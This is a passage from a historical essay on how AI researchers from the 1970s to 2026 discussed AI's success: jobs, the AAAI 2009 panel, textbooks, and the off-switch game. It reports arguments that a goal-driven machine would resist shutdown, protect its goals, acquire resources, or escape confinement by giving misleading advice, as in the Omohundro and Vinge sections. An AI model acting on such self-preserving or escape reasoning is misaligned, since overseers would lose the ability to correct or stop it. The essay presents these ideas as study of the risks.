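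McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book and found it moralistic and incoherent. He objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. He had a point, because disgust is a poor guide to which research to forbid. Work on connecting computers to visual systems, for example, might help produce artificial aids for people who cannot see well, and Rosenberg, who was sympathetic to Weizenbaum's concerns, saw no reason for controversy over such aids. But McCarthy's objection does not settle whether a program should replace a judge. A defendant could reasonably want a human to answer for the sentence, even if a program gave fairer sentences on average.

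Michie also attacked the book for its "demagogy". Powell thinks the two sides had more in common than their quarrel suggests, because Weizenbaum and the Como group all worried about programs that nobody understood, unexpected side effects and how computers would affect people's image of themselves. They disagreed about whether these worries were a reason to leave some things undone. McCarthy had told Michie in 1972 that humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help.

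### Nilsson on employment and income

Nils Nilsson of SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, asked what would happen to people's incomes if AI succeeded in a talk at IJCAI in Karlsruhe in August 1983. He published a longer version in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, the following summer. He wrote that many AI scientists believed machines would inevitably equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty".

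*Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986) summarises Nilsson's argument. Nilsson expected automation to reduce the need for human labour and to create jobs that mostly required little skill. He asked what was so bad about unemployment, and remarked that Adam and Eve seemed to enjoy it. People fear losing both their income and their purpose, and he thought the first fear called for a new way of distributing income rather than the invention of unnecessary jobs. He cited the engineer James Albus's proposal for a National Mutual Fund, which would borrow from the Federal Reserve, invest in automated industries and pay the profits to the public as dividends.

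Readers' replies appeared under the heading *AI's Impact on Employment*. Robert Park of Ohio had shown Nilsson's prediction to friends outside computing, and one typical response was that AI scientists had been watching too much television. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania called the article the kind of fantasy researchers produce when they want funding, and asked how often workers had been allowed to vote on automating their factory. Nilsson answered that workers should also be able to choose automation with an income that did not depend on work, instead of having to choose between a dull job with an income and having neither.

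Joop Schopman of Utrecht doubted that machines would compete with people in everything, but he agreed that unemployment would be enormous. He found a problem with each remedy he considered. Tariffs would protect inefficient industries for a while, slowing automation would make a country less competitive, and paying people who did not work would put a growing burden on the state. Governments could not simply create jobs either, because the owners of automatic factories would move abroad to avoid the taxes. He concluded that no country could prepare alone. A fund that owned part of the factories would be less exposed to owners moving abroad than a government that only taxed them, but a legislature would still have to agree to create the fund, and the fund would have to find factories to invest in.

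Nilsson's article comes closer to a plan than anything the Como group signed. He assumed that AI would succeed completely and described an institution for that case, but nobody was responsible for setting it up and no event would trigger it. The article is also hard to reconcile, at least on jobs, with Russell's recollection that there was little or no consideration of success in the 1980s. Yet Nilsson assumed that machines able to surpass people would keep doing the work people gave them. The magazine printed letters from five readers, who questioned almost everything else in the article but not that assumption.

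### The Laxenburg volume

Robert Trappl of the University of Vienna grew uneasy about his field's effects and persuaded the Austrian science ministry to pay for a study. Colleagues were taking jobs with defence agencies, and some researchers wondered if they were too close to the position of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Trappl invited leading AI researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain to a three-day meeting at Laxenburg in Austria, and planned to bring in sociologists and political scientists later.

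He asked each of them what they expected within ten years in research, other sciences, society and the economy, and invited them to speculate about long-range results. In the resulting volume, the contributors disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. Makoto Nagao of Japan expected intelligent systems to create many more jobs than they destroyed. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade thought unemployment due to AI would not be much of a concern for ten years. Boden expected traditional factory and clerical work to shrink drastically, and was unsure whether enough new jobs would replace it.

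Trappl thought the optimists were probably wrong, and cited American job forecasts for 1982 to 1995. Computer service technicians were expected to have the fastest percentage growth but gain only 53,000 jobs, while building custodians would gain 779,000. He expected expert systems to threaten office workers before robots threatened gardeners, and quoted Herbert Simon's remark that a professor is easier to replace than a dredger operator.

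Trappl described American military projects, already funded, to build a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. He warned that nobody could fully debug such complicated programs. He also applied Wiener's argument about speed to them, warning that in battle there would be too little time to correct an obviously wrong action.

In her chapter, Boden, a prominent scholar of AI, described a BBC programme in which a senior computer scientist at MIT predicted that super-intelligent machines would find people boring and leave them to play among themselves. She counted this among the "ill-judged remarks" by which AI researchers encouraged sensational reporting. She thought such stories made developments that might take decades, if they ever happened, seem imminent, and made people forget that human beings were responsible for what their programs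 did.

Boden's example of the ignorance that worried her was an advertisement whose makers had "asked" six computers which of them was best. All six named the advertiser's model. Viewers who did not know that every machine was running the same program, written for the advertiser, might take the answers seriously. Boden was right that people who defer to machines in this way can come to harm long before anyone builds a superhuman one. But a sensational prediction can still be worth examining, and she criticised the MIT scientist for his complacency without asking whether the machines he predicted were possible or what people should do if they were.

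Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth summer programme, was still working on the subject in 1985, when he published a paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence. He set out six future milestones, from a general theory of problem-solving to machines far more capable than a single person, and estimated when each would arrive. He expected extremely rapid technical growth at the end of this series and suggested some ways to use it well. Like Good, he tried to estimate when an intelligence explosion would happen.

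### Did disappointment change the subject?

One explanation for the attention to jobs, privacy and weapons is that researchers stopped believing in superhuman machines. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, wrote the 1973 British report that found little to show for the field's promises. He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications instead of "building robots", and he was especially critical of Michie's research. He submitted the report in 1972, and Michie knew its criticism was coming when he set the final agenda for Como.

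Powell argues that this threat helps to explain why Michie added benefits to an agenda that had been entirely about threats. She also says the participants were disingenuous in claiming that it was too early to speculate. The timing makes her explanation plausible for Michie, who had a department to save, but it fits McCarthy less well. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo dated May 1973, he discussed government support and volunteered that theoretical progress had been "disappointingly slow", which would be odd if he were mainly protecting his funding.

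The same memo is evidence against disappointment as a general explanation. McCarthy still thought that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, and that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. He also thought people could keep AI from getting out of hand, but that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because the necessary technology would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence. Slow progress may have made him more comfortable with waiting, but he had given the same reason for it before the Lighthill report came out.

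The chronology also fits the explanation poorly. Michie had listed unemployment and military dangers in 1971, before Lighthill's criticism, and much of the later writing about these topics came during a boom. When Trappl organised his study, the US Department of Defense had requested $600 million for military research, mostly in AI, and the European Community was launching a $1.5 billion information technology programme whose largest part was machine intelligence. In 1988 Rosenberg wrote that AI had "well and truly arrived". He chose work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation as his main issues, and considered only the areas of AI with an immediate effect.

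Commercial products and military orders explain this choice better than disappointment does. In the 1980s companies were selling expert systems and armies were ordering autonomous vehicles, so researchers who worried about them could name the people the systems would affect and the officials who could stop them. Researchers could do neither for a machine that might be fifty years away. Disappointment probably did more to change Michie's agenda in 1972 than to shape the books of the following decade, and Nilsson wrote about jobs because he expected AI to succeed.

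## Warnings from outside the field and the AAAI panel, 1990 to 2009

Few AI researchers wrote about an intelligence explosion for more than twenty years after Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at an institute devoted to the subject, listed earlier discussions of it by date. Between Solomonoff's paper and a 2009 book by Nilsson, they named only Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university post. They left out at least one roboticist who was writing about superhuman machines in those years. But their list fits Russell's recollection that most of the people worried by 2010 were outside the field.

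### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist was Hans Moravec, who had a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that a computer would need to do ten trillion calculations a second to match a human brain. A desktop computer did about a million, ten million times too few. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate the gap would close in about 47 years, which agrees with Moravec's forecast of "less than fifty".

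He expected household robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like people in the 2030s. After 2050, machines could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research. Production would move into space, and people would stay on Earth in a nature preserve subsidised by the machines. People dissatisfied with this life could have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer.

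Moravec described success in more detail than most of his colleagues did, but he welcomed it and proposed no precautions. He thought of the machines as our children, who would share our goals and values. His calculation gives no reason to expect this, since a computer as fast as a brain could serve any purpose. The people on the preserve would also depend on the machines continuing to pay for it.

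The robots Moravec predicted are also late, as no robot on sale in 2010 could clean a bathroom and cook a gourmet meal. His argument about hardware has held up better. Bart Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about 2014, took the success of neural networks as evidence for it, because ideas from the mid-1980s had begun to work once researchers had vastly more computing power and data. Moravec, however, had listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s.

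In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a 1993 NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) credits him with popularising the idea that change would then be so rapid that the "human era will be ended", an event he called the Singularity.

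Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the creation of superhuman machines. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so if one country banned the research, another would build the machine first. He also doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to devise advice that seemed helpful but would let it escape. This extends Wiener's point about speed, because the people in charge might not notice the mistake even while watching for it. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023 without a generally superhuman machine, although he had said he would be surprised only if one arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

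### Joy and Yudkowsky

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that people give up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that these fields posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might be able to copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories. Joy did not explain how to get every country and company to comply, the problem that had led Vinge to think bans would fail.

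In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document from the Singularity Institute in California, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design an AI that would benefit people and go on doing so after it had become far more intelligent than they were. He wanted people to build such an AI, but to work out its goals first. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

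Yudkowsky did not expect machines to rebel out of resentment, because he thought selfishness and retaliation were products of evolution that an AI would have only if its designers put them there. He considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. Everybody who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so he wanted to build an AI that understood whatever people use to make that judgement. The AI would also need goals that gave some weight to people's objections, because otherwise it could know that they would object and still solve the problem that way.

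His document looks more like a plan than anything Good or Moravec wrote. One section is subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", and a chapter on policy marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The Institute published guidelines recommending design features to developers, but it had no authority over any laboratory and could only hope that developers would read them.

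By 2008 Yudkowsky was putting more emphasis on the danger. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an academic book on catastrophes, he argued that people misjudge AI because they imagine a human mind inside the machine. An AI might go very quickly from well below human ability to well above it, he wrote, and it could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the matter they are made of. He concluded that researchers needed to solve the problem of an AI's goals before anyone built one.

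### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a machine with a harmless goal might behave badly. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

1. Suppose that a machine has a goal, can predict the effects of its actions, and chooses the action that it expects to serve the goal best. The goal may be as harmless as winning chess games.
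2. More computing power, energy and money would help it to achieve almost any goal. It therefore has a reason to acquire them.
3. It cannot pursue its goal after someone has switched it off. If it understands this, it has a reason to prevent them from doing so.
4. If someone gave it a different goal, it would stop working towards the present one. It therefore has a reason to protect its goal from changes.
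5. A better version of the machine would pursue the goal more effectively. It therefore has a reason to improve itself, and with each improvement it is likely to get better at everything above.

Some invented numbers show how the third step works. A chess machine estimates that it will win 1,000 games if it keeps running and 100 if its operator switches it off tonight, and that the chance of being switched off is 50%. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 550 wins. Disabling the switch would take the time of ten games, leaving 990 wins. A machine built only to maximize wins will therefore disable the switch. Its designers could subtract 1,000 points for touching the switch, which would lower the score for disabling it to minus ten. But they would then have to anticipate the machine's other options, such as copying itself to another computer or persuading somebody to remove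 the switch.

This argument does not depend on the machine having a will, so Samuel's reply to Wiener does not refute it. The drives Omohundro described follow from the goal the programmer supplied, as Samuel said a machine's apparent intentions must. Omohundro also took up whether a machine would let anyone turn it off, a question Turing had left open.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* points out exceptions, such as a machine that aims to consume very little or to make itself stupid, and Omohundro discussed some unusual systems that would want to change their own goals. The argument also assumes that the machine considers the world outside its immediate task. The chess programs of 2008 had no reason to protect themselves because they compared moves on a board and had no representation of their off switch. A machine that did know about its off switch might be too weak to resist its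 owners, and cooperating with them could then serve its goal better.

The argument's conclusion is therefore conditional. If researchers build capable machines that plan towards goals in the real world, they should expect these tendencies and design against them. Nobody had such a machine in 2008, so nobody could test how strong the tendencies would be. But anyone who was sure that people would keep control of advanced AI now had a specific argument to answer.

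### A separate community for AGI

Omohundro presented his paper in March 2008 at the University of Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Its organisers thought that most AI researchers had given up on general intelligence in favour of narrow problems, and they wanted a place to work on the original goal. Omohundro's paper was part of a workshop on social, ethical and "futurological" implications. Unlike the organisers of the Dartmouth programme, this small community discussed the consequences of success at its first conference.

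Its members did not agree that success would be dangerous. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the conference's proceedings, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) complained that nobody at the Institute had set out its main argument clearly, so readers had to construct it themselves. In his reconstruction, an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve very rapidly and end up with values too different from ours to keep humans around. He thought this conclusion followed from the argument's premises, which he rejected.

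Much of the discussion took place at events for enthusiasts. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) described a "Singularity Summit" that the Singularity Institute held in San Francisco in September 2007 for an audience of about 600. On Halloween 2009 Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, spoke on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people in London. Legg ended with a frightening scenario for the early 2020s, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009). By then AAAI had decided that it needed to respond to talk of this kind.

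### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was president of AAAI. He told The New York Times that AAAI would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who were very concerned about intelligent machines. He thought some technologists' ideas had begun to resemble religious belief in the Rapture.

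AAAI was more open-minded in its official instructions to the panel than this suggests, and came close to asking it to plan for success. It asked the panel to consider when and how AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass people, and to review concerns about losing control of them. It also asked the panel to consider what people might do in advance, and whether researchers needed guidelines or autonomous systems needed built-in restrictions.

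The panel had 25 members, including its chairs, Horvitz and Selman. The other members included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Ng of Stanford, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team that built a prize-winning driverless car. Margaret Boden, who had complained in the 1980s about colleagues' sensational remarks, came closest to being an outsider. Moravec, Vinge, Joy, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Russell were not members.

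The AAAI panel had three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of AI progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe led the subgroup on disruptive advances in the shorter term, and David Waltz led the one on ethical and legal questions. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the 25 panel members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

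Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, say they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also wanted to recall the geneticists' 1975 meeting there and hoped to produce an equally crisp report. They thought the two meetings were otherwise different, because the geneticists had faced a sudden advance and had already halted some experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing.

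### What the interim report concluded

Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August 2009. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Its members still saw value in finding better ways to understand and verify the whole range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise surprises. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, distinguish different versions of it, and work out how likely and risky each was.

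The control subgroup then suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. This is hard to reconcile with the call for more research. Scientists can reasonably study an outcome they think improbable, but if the panel's members needed research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, they had little basis for telling the public it was unlikely. The interim report gives no probability, and its only argument for scepticism is the field's slow progress. It mentions Kurzweil, novels, films and earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but not Omohundro's paper, which was by then over a year old and gave a specific reason to worry about control.

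Panel members also disagreed more than the word "overall" suggests. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, believed in much of what the interim report played down. *The Singularity*, a July 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports a conversation with him. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, beginning with automated help systems that were actually helpful. He expected an "AI chain reaction" later, in which a computer would repeatedly improve itself. He would not commit to a date, but he thought computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper article that says he called self-improving machines inevitable and an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

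Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone into the meeting thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and had come out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies were collecting. Horvitz mentioned that some research might have to be done in a high-security laboratory. This idea resembles the physical containment that the geneticists adopted, but it does not appear in the interim report.

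### Was the panel right to see no urgency?

Selman later said the general feeling was that careful study was needed but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He added that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, perhaps even over-hyped.

Given the evidence in 2009, it was reasonable to doubt that superhuman machines were close. Moravec's household robots had not arrived, and Selman recalled that robots still could not really see or hear. Even Thrun's car had driven around "blind". As in 1972, there was no particular experiment to stop. The AAAI panel also did more than earlier groups in the field. While the Como meeting had produced a statement without commitments, the panel had a mandate from the main scientific association, worked for months, and published recommendations that researchers could act on.

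"Not soon" is a weak answer from a panel on the long term. If machines might surpass people in forty years, researchers have forty years to prepare, and AAAI had asked the panel what to do with that time. McCarthy had argued in 1972 that researchers should wait until they understood intelligence better. The panel's case for waiting was less explicit and depended more on progress continuing at about the same pace. That assumption failed within about five years. Selman admits that researchers did not anticipate the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and that many of them had moved away from neural networks altogether. Grosz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), list "technical surprises" among the panel's findings, with deep learning as an example. The interim report does not mention deep learning, so the example may be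 hindsight.

AAAI had good reasons to choose members from inside the field. Judging whether machines could escape control requires knowing how they work, and AAAI wanted to find out what the field itself thought. But this meant that nobody whose warnings had prompted the study was there to defend them. The panel did recommend involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in later work, but mostly on questions such as liability and machines that appear to have feelings.

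Itamar Arel, an engineer who worked on machine learning, thought the interim report reflected its authors' disappointment with AI. In comments printed when Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the report in a book, he wrote that researchers should assume human-level machines were plausible and start asking how much time people would have to keep control of them. Vinge, who also commented, was surprisingly untroubled. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

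### The final report

The panel seems never to have issued a final report, though The New York Times had expected one by the end of 2009. The version of the chairs' report that Horvitz and Selman published in 2012 still included the sentence saying that the final report had not come out. AAAI's page on the panel, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, has the chairs' report, slides from a July 2009 briefing at IJCAI and the newspaper article, but no final report. Horvitz does not mention one in his later accounts of the panel.

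*Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) explains that the AAAI panel had raised too many questions for a single meeting, so Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a series of studies, one every five years for a century. His list of topics includes the loss of control of AI systems, how it might happen, and what people could do to prevent it. He still thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would cause more harm than the dangers some people feared, but he no longer proposed simply telling the public that those dangers were remote.

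### The nearer dangers

The panel was more willing to prepare for crime than for machines escaping control. Its members imagined malicious software that would learn about people and organisations over long periods and then secretly do harm. They knew of no such software, but recommended work on security, cryptography and detecting intruders "in advance of evidence" that criminals were trying it. There was no direct evidence of machines escaping control either, but the control subgroup recommended reassurance for that danger. The difference is understandable, because computer viruses already existed and criminals had an obvious motive to improve them.

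These forecasts have held up fairly well, although the panel attached no dates to them. In 2014 Horvitz still described "criminal AI" as something one could imagine. The scientists had also asked in 2009 what a criminal could do with software that passed for a human voice, and in 2019 an insurer reported that thieves had used an imitation of an executive's voice to get about €220,000 from a British energy company. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. This differed a little from the virus that learned, which the panel had expected, because the attackers directed a general-purpose system that Anthropic had built for legitimate customers.

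Verification, the panel's main technical recommendation on control, has proved harder. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) writes that the older methods based on probability and utility theory had clear meanings and sound foundations, whereas much of the detailed operation of today's generative models "remains a mystery". Researchers now study these models by experiment, much as biologists study nervous systems. Horvitz and two other former panel members, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, also wrote a paper with Vincent Conitzer. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) says that the next several decades may be a turning point for humanity comparable to the industrial revolution.

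## What AI textbooks told students about success, 1995 to 2026

Far more students have probably used Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* than have read the AAAI panel's report. More than 600 universities and colleges adopted the first edition, and about 1,200 used the third. Its four editions, published in 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020, show how two mainstream researchers changed what they told students about success.

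### Raising the question, 1995 and 2003

The closing section of the 1995 edition, "What If We Do Succeed?", mentioned good and bad outcomes but, as Russell recalls, reached no firm conclusions. His thinking at the time helps explain why. Russell says that in 1994 he could see that AI might bring enormous benefits and massive unemployment, and that machines smarter than people might be hard to control. He compares people's position to that of gorillas, whose ancestors would have been unwise to produce humans. But in 1994 he did not yet understand exactly why people would lose control. Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, people design their machines and could presumably design obedient ones.

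The reason Wiener gave in 1960 was that designers may put the wrong purpose into a machine. Russell later adopted much the same explanation but took many years to make it part of the textbook's account of what AI is.

In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig listed the most notable changes to each of the book's eight parts. Most concerned methods for building better systems, such as faster planning and new learning algorithms. The last change they listed was a new section on the ethical implications of AI. The introductory chapter still had no section on risk.

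### Three and a half pages on the end of the human race

Russell and Norvig wrote much more about this in the third edition. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* describes the book's section on ethics and risks, which discusses six risks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or use AI for undesirable ends, and it might become unclear who was accountable for a decision. Russell and Norvig gave each of these five risks a paragraph or two, and spent three and a half pages on the sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

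Russell and Norvig asked whether AI was more dangerous than ordinary software, and gave three ways it could go wrong. One is that a system may be mistaken about the state of the world, as when a missile defence system wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack.

A system may also have the wrong utility function, the rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Their example is a machine that minimises human suffering. Suppose its score is the sum of everyone's suffering over time, counted as a negative number. People suffer a little even in paradise, so any future with people in it scores below zero, and only a future without people gets the highest possible score, which is zero. The machine would therefore do best by killing everyone as soon as it could. This could happen without any bug or malice, and a programmer could easily think the rule sounded humane.

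The remaining danger was that a system that learns may develop behaviour nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious danger and thought it unique to AI. They quoted Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, including the proviso about docility. They also cited Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognising that their designs may be flawed. They added that a fixed utility function would not be enough, because circumstances and moral views change. A very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But letting a machine revise its own values is risky too. It might learn that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and then apply the same reasoning to human brains.

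They then discussed Omohundro's chess program and Minsky's version of the Riemann hypothesis story. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

This is a better account of the danger than the AAAI panel's interim report gave at about the same time. Students could learn from the textbook why a machine with no ill will might be dangerous, but much less about what to do, since it called for "safeguards" without explaining how to design them. The textbook also included this account before Russell, one of its authors, was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream of the field, which he says happened only by 2013.

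### A change in the definition of AI

In the fourth edition, published in April 2020, Russell and Norvig added a section called "Risks and Benefits of AI" to the introductory chapter and put the word "safety" in the title of a chapter near the end. They also redefined the subject. In earlier editions, the aim was to build machines that maximise expected utility, with the designers supplying the utility function. In the fourth, they no longer assumed that the machine knows the right objective.

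Russell calls the older approach the standard model. Designers specify what counts as good, and the machine works out how to get it. To choose between actions, it calculates the expected utility of each:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the machine takes the action) × (utility of the outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. As the machine learns more about the world, it can revise the probabilities, but it does not revise the utilities. From the 1980s onwards, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world but still assumed that machines would know the objective perfectly. That assumption is reasonable for chess, whose rules define winning, but not for medical treatment, where a machine cannot know in advance how a particular patient weighs a longer life against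 less pain.

Russell thinks the mistake came from applying a sensible definition of human intelligence to machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions can achieve their own objectives, but a machine's objectives come from somebody else, who may have written them down badly. His example in *Human Compatible* is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which designers typically program to maximise the chance that a user clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks the algorithms have learned to change people by pushing them towards more extreme views. He also blames the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, a much larger claim that would need evidence about voters as well as algorithms. But the example does show how a machine could achieve its stated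 objective by a method that its designers had not considered.

Russell proposes instead a machine that is designed to satisfy people's preferences but is not told what they are. It starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities according to what people choose, request, forbid or leave alone. Russell and his colleagues call this an assistance game. A person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

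A machine that is uncertain about what people want behaves differently from one in the standard model because it can expect people to give it more information. If it had no way to learn more, it could average the possible utility functions and maximise the result, just like a machine in the standard model, so uncertainty alone would not change its behaviour much.

### The off-switch example

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper presented at IJCAI in 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used this idea to analyse when a robot would let a person switch it off. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The owner knows which, but the robot does not. It has three options:

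- It can act immediately. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the owner what it intends to do and leave the off switch alone. An owner who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A robot that only averaged over its uncertainty would act, because 2 is more than 0, but one that takes account of what the owner knows will defer, because 8 is more than 2. It leaves the switch alone without needing a rule against disabling it, because the owner's decision prevents the bad outcome.

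Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gets the +10 only when the action is good and the owner is right, and the −30 when the action is bad and the owner is wrong. The value of deferring becomes 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−30) = 8 − 14*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

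The threshold makes sense if the owner's reaching for the switch is treated as evidence that the action is harmful. With an error rate of 10%, it raises the probability of harm from 20% to about 69% and lowers the expected value of going ahead from 2 to about −18, so the robot should let the owner switch it off. With an error rate of exactly 3/7, the probability of harm rises only to 25%, and the expected value of going ahead is zero. If the error rate is higher than that, the robot would do better to ignore the attempt.

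A robot that is more confident in its own judgement will also tolerate less human error, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Deferring is better if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
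| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

The last row describes a machine that is certain of its objective and of what the action will do. It gains nothing by deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes, and it loses by deferring to one who might. A machine with a fixed objective is certain what to pursue, so it has no reason to consult anyone about its objective, even if its designers wrote it down wrongly.

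The table also shows the main weakness of the proposal. As the robot learns what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer. That is harmless if it has learned correctly, because it will seldom need correcting. But if its designers gave zero probability to something that people care about, no evidence can raise that probability. The robot could then become confident in the wrong answer and treat its owner's objections as errors. Russell acknowledges that the proof that such a robot will not leave people worse off depends on assumptions about its starting probabilities.

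Learning what people want from their behaviour is hard as well. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might infer that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and altering them might be easier than satisfying them. Russell makes this complaint about social media. A machine designed to serve people's preferences could therefore have the same fault as one designed to maximise clicks, unless its designers decide which preferences count.

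The off-switch argument is still an advance on Omohundro's pessimistic conclusion, because it gives a condition under which a capable machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Engineers would have to build systems that meet this condition, and the 2020 textbook could not teach them a general method for doing so. Russell says that researchers still need to rebuild search, planning, game playing and other areas without assuming a known objective.

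In the global edition, Russell and Norvig give about four of more than 1,070 pages of main text to a section on unknown preferences. They spend whole chapters on search, constraint problems and planning, which usually start from a known goal. The nineteen-page section on the ethics of AI includes safety, but also weapons, privacy, bias and work. A student could accept the new definition in the introduction and still spend most of the course learning to build machines that pursue a known goal.

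The publisher's page for the book, Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence*, still offered the fourth edition in 2026, and there does not seem to be a newer one. The book's account of what to do if AI succeeds therefore dates from more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Other textbooks

Other widely used textbooks mostly contain less about losing control of AI. The fifth edition of George Luger's *Artificial Intelligence* begins with "From Eden to ENIAC", a section on attitudes towards intelligence and human artifice that introduces students to old hopes and fears about made things. The closing chapter is about AI as an empirical science, not about what people should do if the science succeeds.

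David Poole and Alan Mackworth paid more attention to social effects. In *Retrospect and Prospect*, the last chapter of their second edition, they call for legislation on robots and professional codes of ethics for robot designers. They also ask how robots should make decisions as they become more autonomous, and whether robots should have rights. In slides for the third edition, Poole and Mackworth (2023) ask what superintelligent AI will bring. They raise the possibility that people will no longer be needed to provide food, clothing and housing, and mention smart weapons and automated terrorists. They ask whose values or goals such systems will use, which is close to the alignment problem, but not whether people could correct a system that had the wrong ones.

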